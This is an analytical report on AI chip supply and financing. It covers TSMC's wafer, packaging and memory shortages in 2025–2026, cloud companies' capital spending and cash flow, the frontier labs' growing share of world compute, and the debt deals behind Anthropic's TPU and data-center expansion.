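The companies don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI infers them. For demand, it estimates the number of chips by dividing each designer's accelerator revenue by an estimated selling price. It then uses each chip's die size, yield, memory and package size to calculate how many wafers and how much memory went into the chips. It estimates supply differently for each component.

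| Component | Basis of the supply estimate | Supply for chips produced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC's revenue at each node, wafer prices and TSMC's market share | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the market: $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | About $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | Outside estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

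In simplified form, the logic estimate works as follows. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion. If $107 billion of that came from wafers, the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes, which brought in 60% of wafer revenue, earned about $64 billion. At an average of $20,000 a wafer, that is 3.2 million wafers. TSMC has 90% of the market, so the whole industry made about 3.6 million. Epoch AI's figure is slightly lower, partly because it counts wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, to allow for the 16 weeks between making a die and shipping the accelerator. If the average price were $18,000 instead, the industry would have made about 4 million wafers, and AI's share would be 11% rather than 12%.

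Several inputs to Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain. When Nvidia sells two generations of chip in the same quarter, its revenue doesn't show how many of each it sold. Nvidia and AMD also hold parts and unfinished chips. Epoch AI estimates these from the companies' balance sheets, assuming, for example, that their raw materials for AI chips are mostly HBM. It makes no such adjustment for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates what they used. To allow for errors in its inputs, Epoch AI draws each one at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the median. This doesn't correct an assumption that is wrong in every draw. Still, an error would have to be about sevenfold to remove the difference between 12% and 90%.

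TSMC's accounts offer a rough check. Twelve percent of 3.35 million wafers is about 400,000, which would bring in $8 billion at $20,000 each, or 7% of TSMC's revenue. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue. If most of that packaging was for AI chips, wafers and packaging together come to around 17%. On its January 2026 call, TSMC said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage of its revenue.

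A high share may not mean a shortage. Epoch AI compares packaging use with estimated capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. But it compares HBM use with the value of HBM sold. Few products other than AI accelerators need HBM, so AI designers would buy almost all of it even in a glut. Nor does the 12% share for logic rule out a shortage, because it is a share of the wafers that fabs sold, and they could probably have made few more. On its third-quarter earnings call in October 2025, TSMC described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to StatementDog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

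The shares show how much AI designers could gain by taking capacity from other buyers. Taking the last 10% of packaging capacity would have given them only 11% more chips. But most wafers were still going into phones, PCs and other products, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those products. Packaging was therefore the tighter limit on AI chips in 2025, even though wafers were also in short supply.

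### The shortage spreads in 2026

AI chip designers then moved from 5 nm processes, which most of their 2025 chips used, to the busier 3 nm node. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm, as do many phone and PC processors. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose by about 63% from 3 nm wafers and about 11% from 5 nm wafers, assuming wafers made up a constant share of its sales.

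The table lists the inputs that TSMC's managers described as scarce, mostly on calls with investors. The June entry comes from *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), which reports what chief executive C.C. Wei told journalists after the annual shareholders' meeting.

| Date | What was scarce |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Wafers and packaging for AI |
| January 2026 | Wafers |
| April 2026 | Wafers, especially at 3 nm, and packaging |
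| June 2026 | Machines for making advanced chips |
| July 2026 | Packaging, test machines and advanced wafers |
| October 2026 | Advanced wafers and machines |

In January, Wei had asked the large cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for the chips. They replied that they had been planning their power supply for five or six years and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. In July, Wei said on the TSMC call that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, although the cloud companies' reply might suggest that the constraint had moved from packaging to wafers. He also welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reasoning makes sense only if some customers could have got more wafers but had no way to package them.

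The shortage therefore spread to wafers and machines while packaging remained short. A designer of server processors that don't need CoWoS may be short only of wafers, while a designer of accelerators needs wafers, packaging and memory, and is limited by whichever is scarcest. AI agents have added to the competition for wafers, because running them takes more ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafer supply between CPUs and accelerators. Even some cheap chips made on decades-old processes ran short, because AI data centers need so many of them to manage power.

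The size of the wafer shortage is uncertain. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said investors assumed that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". A fab owner adding 25% to capacity each year would close a 50% gap in just under two years if demand stayed flat, but would never close it if demand also grew 25% a year.

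### Memory and rental prices

Memory makers and TSMC have responded differently to scarcity. Wei said in July that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 67.7%. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so a product that sells for $100 costs $14 to make at the memory company's margin and about $32 at TSMC's. Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much for wafers, but said that customers could not survive it. In January, finance chief Wendell Huang said that TSMC's recent price rises had only just covered inflation in its costs.

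Many buyers who would pay TSMC more for wafers thus still have to wait, while memory buyers can usually get some supply by paying more. As a result, memory makes up a growing share of an accelerator's component costs. For example, if memory accounts for $40 of every $100 spent on components and its price doubles, the total rises to $140 and memory's share to 57%. A Morgan Stanley analyst on the July call described memory as a big chunk of AI capital spending.

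Higher memory prices also affect non-AI products. On TSMC's April call, Wei told investors that these prices had weakened the market for PCs and phones, especially among price-sensitive buyers. By June, he expected PC makers to use less memory and lower their specifications. A phone maker that cancels a cheap model because memory is too expensive no longer needs processors for that model. The memory shortage can therefore free some logic wafers for AI, although TSMC's phone chips go mostly into expensive models, whose sales have held up better.

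GPU rental prices are also evidence of a shortage. The hourly rents that cloud companies charge rose by about 30% during the shortage, whereas the rent for a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive. With price-performance improving 49% a year, a chip that rents for $3 an hour should rent for about $2 an hour after a year. If the 30% rise took a year, the chip would instead rent for $3.90, almost double the expected price. Rents are in one way better evidence than TSMC's statements, because they are prices that customers paid, while TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong.

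### TSMC's results and building plans

TSMC's third-quarter results, published on October 15, 2026, show how much a manufacturer can earn in a shortage. Revenue was $46.7 billion, gross margin was 66.4% and net profit was 69% higher than a year earlier, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the earnings call. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth from slightly above 40% to about 44%, but kept its capital expenditure budget at $60 to $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) confirms the new forecast and the budget.

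Wei said that nearly 20 fabs were under construction. Including packaging plants, TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six overseas. Several of the fabs will make 3 nm chips. One in Tainan, Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, and the second Arizona fab is due to follow in the third quarter of 2027. On the October call, Wei announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. TSMC's second fab in Japan is also due in 2028.

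TSMC is changing its policy by building new 3 nm fabs. In the past, it stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target and invested in the next node instead. The extra fab in Tainan is a copy of an existing one, and TSMC already has fabs and experienced staff there, but volume production will still not start until at least 14 months after the announcement.

TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 despite all this construction, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report of the same call. Much of the reason is that only two of the new 3 nm fabs start in 2027, neither will have a full year of production, and the other two don't start until 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027, but Apple and other phone companies want 2 nm chips too, and most accelerators on sale that year will still use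 older nodes.

### Money is not what holds TSMC back

At the end of September, TSMC had $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for two years of capital expenditure at the current rate. It is spending more than ever, but the share of revenue it spends is not much larger. Capital expenditure was about 34% of revenue in 2025 and will be about 35% in 2026 if TSMC meets its forecasts. Huang said in April that he expected revenue to keep growing faster than capital expenditure over the next several years.

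Earlier spending decisions caused part of the 2026 shortage. TSMC spent an average of about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Because fabs take so long to build, more spending in 2023 and 2024, when AI demand was already surging, would have helped most in 2026. Spending didn't increase until 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion.

This restraint was understandable at the time. TSMC's previous big expansion plan, for $100 billion over three years, dated from 2021, during the pandemic boom in electronics. The boom ended, and according to Wei, markets outside AI did not bottom out and begin a mild recovery until 2025. AI accelerators were then still less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue. A manufacturer that had built for the most optimistic AI forecasts of 2023 would have profited enormously, but few people in the industry were predicting the present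 level of demand.

### Machines and building time

TSMC is now trying to expand faster, and its most immediate obstacle is getting enough machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports figures from Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive. Late in 2025, TSMC estimated how much equipment it would need for the following year. Its needs had grown to 1.5 times that estimate by the end of March 2026 and 1.9 times by July. Hou attributed the increase to the number of new fabs, though TSMC also needs machines to upgrade old ones.

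Over the same period, the midpoint of the company's 2026 budget rose only 15%, from $54 billion to $62 billion, and Wei attributed part of that increase to higher machine prices. The article notes that the number of machines and their cost needn't rise together. Another likely reason for the gap is that TSMC pays for much of its equipment around the time of delivery. If a supplier can't deliver a machine until 2027 or 2028, ordering it adds little to the 2026 budget. This would also explain why TSMC left the budget unchanged in October, when it raised its sales forecast.

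TSMC's statements on equipment have not been entirely consistent. In June, Wei said that the machines TSMC needed were in short supply and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. In July, Huang told investors that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October, he said that the supply of machines was tight but that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance. Huang's July statement could still be accurate if TSMC had already fitted its plans to the machines it expected to get. In that case, the shortage would limit how many fabs TSMC can plan without delaying those already planned. ASML's limited output of EUV machines is the best-known part of the problem, but a new fab also needs its other machines to run.

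While it waits for new fabs, TSMC is trying to get more output from its existing ones. It is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and closing two old fabs, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch, to free space for leading-edge work. Wei also said that using AI in the fabs had raised productivity by 1% or 2%. These measures help with the shortage in 2026 and 2027, but they can't double output.

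Taiwan's electricity supply could become another limit. When an analyst asked in January about power for AI data centers, Wei replied that he worried first about having enough power in Taiwan to expand TSMC's own fabs. On the same call, another analyst said that TSMC was struggling to develop engineers quickly enough and asked how large the shortage was. Wei discussed construction times and productivity but not the number of engineers, so his answer isn't evidence either way on whether trained people are a major bottleneck.

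### The fear of idle fabs

TSMC's managers could order more machines for later years and start more buildings now, but they hold back mainly out of caution. Customers' forecasts are hard to trust even when each customer is honest. If three AI companies each expect to win half of a market, together they will order 50% more chips than the market needs. Wei made the same point in July, when he said that he believed every customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

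TSMC therefore checks for itself that customers are using the chips and not storing them. Its staff look at data center sites, construction progress and server racks, and by October it had sent teams to the United States to check the power supply as well. Stockpiling makes demand look stronger than it is, and orders can collapse when customers use up their stocks instead.

Wei also expects demand to be strong until 2029 or 2030 but said he couldn't rule out a dip before then. The October results came out during a fall in Asian chip shares, as investors worried about interest rates and whether AI companies could keep paying for data centers. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. TSMC replied that it saw no sign of weakening demand.

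In the third quarter of 2026, every $100 of TSMC's sales cost about $34 to produce. In 2025, depreciation and pay for production staff made up 57% of production cost. If that share still holds, about $19 of the $34 is fixed and $15 varies with output. The table uses these figures to estimate how much a slump would hurt TSMC in a few scenarios, assuming prices don't change.

| Scenario | Sales | Production cost | Gross margin |
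|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $100 | $34 | 66% |
| Sales fall 30% | $70 | $30 | 58% |
| Capacity doubles, sales stay flat | $100 | $53 | 47% |
| Capacity doubles, sales fall 30% | $70 | $49 | 30% |

Even in the last case, TSMC would make money after paying for research and administration, which currently cost about $8 per $100 of sales. The real result would be somewhat worse, because new fabs cost more than the older ones they would join and customers would demand lower prices. Still, the danger is a large loss of profit rather than bankruptcy. Gross profit would fall by about two thirds, and the margin would be far below the 56% or more that TSMC has told investors to expect over the business cycle. TSMC could financially withstand more risk than it takes, but its shareholders have little reason to want it to take more.

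TSMC prefers commitments it can slow down. In July, it announced another $100 billion for at least four more plants in Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace depended on the market and on customers. TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Musk's planned Terafab, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. This could give it more output with less of its own money at risk.

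Competition may be making TSMC bolder. In April, Wei said that TSMC based its capacity plans on customers' demand, not on competitors. In July, after an analyst pointed out that a long shortage could drive customers away, he said that TSMC always considered competition. By October, he was saying that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. Analysts expect the budget to keep rising. 张 gives an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Most of that money would not increase output until 2029 or later.

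### How supply can grow so fast in a shortage

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. In October 2026, Epoch AI found some signs that this growth was slowing, but they were not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause between product generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

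Google's chips show how fast supply can still rise. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this was double the previous quarter's computing power, although the number of chips rose only 65%. In January, all the AI chips in the world had the computing power of just over 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

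Supply can grow this fast during a shortage, because a shortage means that buyers want more at the current price than sellers can provide. Suppose sellers deliver 100 units in a year when buyers want 130. If supply then grows 2.5-fold and demand triples, sellers deliver 250 units and buyers want 390. The unmet share of demand rises from 23% to 36%.

Packaging capacity seems to account for most of the growth in computing power in 2025. Epoch AI uses estimates with midpoints of about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between those dates, TSMC could have packaged about 312,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025, or 2.1 times as many. Better chips would have needed to add only another 20% for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. In 2024 TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year, but capacity rose by almost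 90% during 2025. Packaging lines take less time and money to build than fabs, so a shortage of packaging is easier to relieve than a shortage of wafers.

The wafers for these chips came partly from new capacity and partly from capacity that would otherwise have served other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 21%. In dollars, computing revenue rose from an average of $17.7 billion a quarter to $31.8 billion. Smartphone revenue also rose slightly, from $8.8 billion to $9.8 billion. Phone makers have therefore not lost sales at TSMC in dollar terms, but AI and other computing chips have taken most of the growth. (The number of wafers going into phones may still have fallen, because average wafer prices have been rising.)

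The table gives a simple projection of how long this can continue. It assumes that advanced-node capacity grows 25% a year, starts with AI's 12% share in 2025 and doubles the number of wafers for AI each year. The 25% comes from a TSMC presentation, quoted by an analyst on the July call, in which combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grew at that rate from 2022 to 2027. It is probably too low for all advanced nodes together, because 2 nm capacity is growing much faster and Wei said that TSMC's plans had become larger since the presentation.

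| Year | All advanced wafers | Wafers for AI accelerators | Left for other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| 2026 | 125 | 24 | 101 |
| 2027 | 156 | 48 | 108 |
| 2028 | 195 | 96 | 99 |
| 2029 | 244 | 192 | 52 |

For the first two years, AI can double its use of wafers while other products also get more. Those products will still be in short supply if demand for them grows faster than their supply, as it is for server CPUs. In 2028 their wafer supply begins to shrink, and in 2029 it nearly halves. If capacity grew 40% a year instead, other products would still get more wafers in 2029 than in 2028, but fewer in 2030. Building fabs faster would therefore delay the decline by a year or two, after which AI chip production could grow only as fast as fab capacity.

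## Spending accounts and how long buyers can pay for faster growth

New fabs will keep AI chip production growing only as long as buyers can pay for the chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Three of the four companies spent more on capital expenditure than their operations brought in as cash.

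### Spending and cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The free cash flow figures in the table and Microsoft's quarterly spending come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. The other figures come from Fitzgerald.

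| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

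The companies define these figures slightly differently, and a single quarter can mislead. A $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs to sell reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Microsoft's looks better than it might have because some outside data center capacity arrived late. That delay, rather than a lack of money, also led Microsoft to cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global expects cash flow at six large buyers (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

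Alphabet already depends on outside money. Its capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow in the quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

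The October results sent the share price down more than 12% in a day. Lenders are charging more than before, but they still consider Alphabet a safe borrower. 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, a Hong Kong report, gives the price of insuring Alphabet's debt against default as 0.84% of the insured sum per year. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a default risk of at most 1.4% a year (0.84 / 0.6).

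How long that lasts depends on how much faster spending grows than income. Gerut gives $300 billion as Alphabet's expected capital expenditure for 2027, though Alphabet has said only that spending will increase significantly. The table assumes that capital expenditure then keeps growing 50% a year. It also assumes that operating cash flow starts at $169 billion a year, the third quarter's annualized figure, and grows 25% a year, the current growth rate of Alphabet's revenue.

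| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $211 billion | $300 billion | $89 billion |
| 2028 | $264 billion | $450 billion | $186 billion |
| 2029 | $330 billion | $675 billion | $345 billion |

Alphabet has shown that it can raise the sum needed for 2027. In 2029 it would have to raise almost four times as much, on top of what it already owed. So the richest buyers can probably keep up their current pace for two or three years, but after that they would depend more each year on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a fab.

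### Promises to buy

Buyers have also signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for equipment, electricity or buildings that they will receive in future years. These sums don't appear among a buyer's debts before delivery (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). The largest buyers use different rules to count their commitments, so adding up their totals would be misleading.

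Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by almost $500 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They reached $811 billion at the end of June, of which about $200 billion fell due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026). The June total covered electricity, data centers, goods for resale and content licences as well as AI chips. By the end of September, the commitments had risen to $924 billion. Leases that have not yet begun and other obligations bring the total to $1.08 trillion, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that some of it runs past 2031.

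Such contracts give suppliers a reason to expand, and they make it harder for Alphabet to cut back if AI disappoints. They give the owner of a fab less assurance. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, for example, and a promise to Broadcom doesn't oblige anyone to fill a TSMC fab in 2030. Alphabet's commitments are about 150 times the roughly $6 billion in customer prepayments that TSMC held at the end of 2025.

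Alphabet has also made conditional promises. It guarantees $48 billion of other companies' data center rent, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and has promised another $27.7 billion of guarantees, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space. Alphabet's conditional obligations total $98.5 billion, according to 信報, including possible duties to buy AI chip systems back from customers. Alphabet would have to pay most of this in a slump, when its own income from AI would also be falling.

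### Chips, buildings and fabs

Most of the money goes to servers. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in computing infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centers. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆涵之, 2026). Amazon's spending is harder to split because only $51 billion of its $79 billion was for its cloud division. If computing equipment made up 65% to 75% of spending at Amazon's cloud division and at the other three companies, the four companies spent roughly $120 to $135 billion on it in the quarter.

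Alphabet writes off servers over six years and data centers over seven to 40 years. A company that stops expanding can keep using its buildings and power connections and fill them with better chips, so its compute could continue to grow on a budget that pays only for servers.

TSMC's capital budget of $60 to $64 billion for 2026 is about 8.5% of what the four buyers plan to spend. In principle, they could double TSMC's investment by giving up about a twelfth of their own budgets. But they would be buying fewer chips now in exchange for more in 2028 or 2029, and a company that paid for a fab by itself would also want a guaranteed share of its output. The 8.5% figure also overstates TSMC's spending on AI chips, because its fabs serve makers of phones and PCs too. Still, the comparison suggests that a shortage of fabs in the next few years would come from caution about future demand rather than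 a lack of money in the AI industry today.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

The leading AI labs can grow faster than the chip industry for a while, because they use only a small part of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to advertising and recommendation systems, smaller labs, openly available models and other uses of AI, such as video generation and biology.

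Neither lab publishes how many chips it uses, but OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but provides 2.5 times the computing power. With Nvidia's recent sales mix, a megawatt can power about 945 H100-equivalents. That would give OpenAI 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 1.74 million after allowing for its older chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million.

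The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because its estimated capacity of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but if installation takes three months, only 16 million were running. On that assumption, the two labs' share of running capacity was (1.74 + 1.19) / 16, or 18%.

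If installation takes six months instead, only 12 million were running and the share was 24%. But Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. If its compute was also 42% of OpenAI's, the two labs together had about 15%. That estimate could be too low, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

The labs rent nearly all their compute. According to Epoch AI, five large cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. So a lab can grow by taking over chips that somebody else was using. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and the industry didn't have to make any new chips for the deal.

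OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two labs start with 20% and both rates continue, their share after t years is:

20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. The last row counts five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI), which had roughly 38% of operational compute on Epoch AI's central estimates.

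| Starting share | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after 2 years | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times | 3 times | 36% | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4 times | 3 times | 27% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 51% | 2.9 |
| 38% (five labs) | 4 times | 3 times | 68% | 2.6 |

The labs' starting share matters less than how fast the world's compute grows. If that growth slows to 2.5-fold, matching recent chip sales, the two labs would hold 80% of the total before the end of 2028. They might well not get that far, because much of the remaining compute is under long contracts, and Google and Meta earn a lot from the recommendation systems that run on theirs. The labs would have to pay more and more to displace such uses, which could slow their growth well before they reach 80%.

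Buyers may also choose to grow more slowly. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. But it still plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion, which fits the old trend.

A lab can also devote more of its own compute to one training run. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025, so a run that used 2.5% of them, the typical figure given earlier, would have taken almost a quarter of OpenAI's.

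### The bill once that room is gone

Once the labs can't increase their share of the world's compute any further, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does. At the long-run rate of improvement, a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, so spending has to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1, each year. An industry that spends $1 trillion in one year would need to spend about $3.1 trillion the next year and $9.5 trillion the year after.

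The table compares this with world output, which is assumed to start at $120 trillion and grow 5% a year. It also shows spending that grows 70% a year, roughly the recent rate for the large cloud companies.

| Years after $1 trillion | World output | Spending for fourfold growth | Share of output | Spending at 70% growth | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
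| 1 | $126 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 2.4% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2 | $132 trillion | $9.5 trillion | 7.2% | $2.9 trillion | 2.2% |
| 3 | $139 trillion | $29 trillion | 21% | $4.9 trillion | 3.5% |
| 4 | $146 trillion | $90 trillion | 61% | $8.4 trillion | 5.7% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories. Fourfold annual growth in new compute would take nearly all of that investment by the third year. Spending could grow 70% a year for several years longer, but new compute would then grow only about 2.2-fold a year, or 2.5-fold if price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year. Even with that improvement, fourfold growth couldn't last, because spending would reach $7.2 trillion in the second year.

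Spending would have to rise faster in the first year than the table shows. If the world's stock tripled last year, say from 1 unit to 3, the industry added 2 units. To quadruple the stock to 12 this year, it has to add 9 units, which is 4.5 times as many. Spending would have to rise about 3.5-fold this year, then 3.1-fold in each later year.

Fab owners would have to expand just as fast. If TSMC's investment stayed at 8.5% of the buyers' spending, it would reach about $800 billion a year when buyers spent $9.5 trillion a year. That is 13 times TSMC's 2026 budget and would pay for nearly 30 leading-edge fabs a year at today's prices. The fabs' owners would have to start building them years before the buyers' money arrived.

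Actual plans fall far short of what a fourfold increase in new compute would require. In June, Bogaart and colleagues projected that the largest cloud companies would make $770 billion of capital expenditures in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald also expects about $1 trillion from the four buyers in 2027, up about 37%. With price-performance improving 30% to 49%, that would multiply new compute by only 1.8 to 2. 第一财经 mentions industry forecasts of $1.3 trillion, which would multiply it by 2.3 to 2.7, about the current growth rate.

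Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop when the labs can no longer raise their spending as quickly, since the stock of chips would still grow and labs could keep training new models on the chips they had. But compute at the leading labs would grow more slowly than it has since 2023, unless AI had begun to change the economy that funds it.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

A lab can buy chips before it has the money for them if lenders will finance the purchase. Anthropic, for example, spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. In November of that year, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's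 revenue surged in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of it is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for this deal borrows the money, buys the server racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

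| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield + 1 point | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders have no such protection and are repaid last. The interest rate on the A2 debt is 2.75 percentage points lower than on the B debt, a difference worth $660 million a year on the A2 debt. Broadcom's support saves at most that amount there, because part of the difference reflects the order of repayment.

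Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for 1.43 gigawatts of data centers at five sites. Developers build them and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google would cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying. Per gigawatt, the two deals come to roughly $34 billion of debt for chips and $11 billion for buildings. The chips' share, about three quarters, matches Microsoft's, though the debt figures exclude the developers' own money.

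Anthropic's growth has made the $34.5 billion debt look much safer. If Anthropic repaid it in equal instalments over five years at 6% interest, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year. That would be over 90% of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but about 13% of the reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

The racks are less reliable security. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic would still owe about $22 billion after two years. If their resale value falls in line with the price of new compute, the racks would then be worth about $20 billion with price-performance improving 30% a year, or $15.5 billion at 49%. (They could be worth much more during a chip shortage.) Lenders therefore rely mostly on Anthropic's revenue and on Broadcom.

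Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading labs, which seems right for 2026 and 2027. According to Forkast, a second deal of $36 billion on the same model was under discussion in August. Anthropic has arranged much more compute overall, judging by the title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

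The case is weaker evidence about later years, because the guarantors' capacity is limited too. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's prices, the chips alone would need up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share as before, it would guarantee about $600 billion. The risks are also connected. Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor and guarantor, so if Anthropic failed, Google would simultaneously lose a large customer, write down an investment and have to pay other companies' rent.

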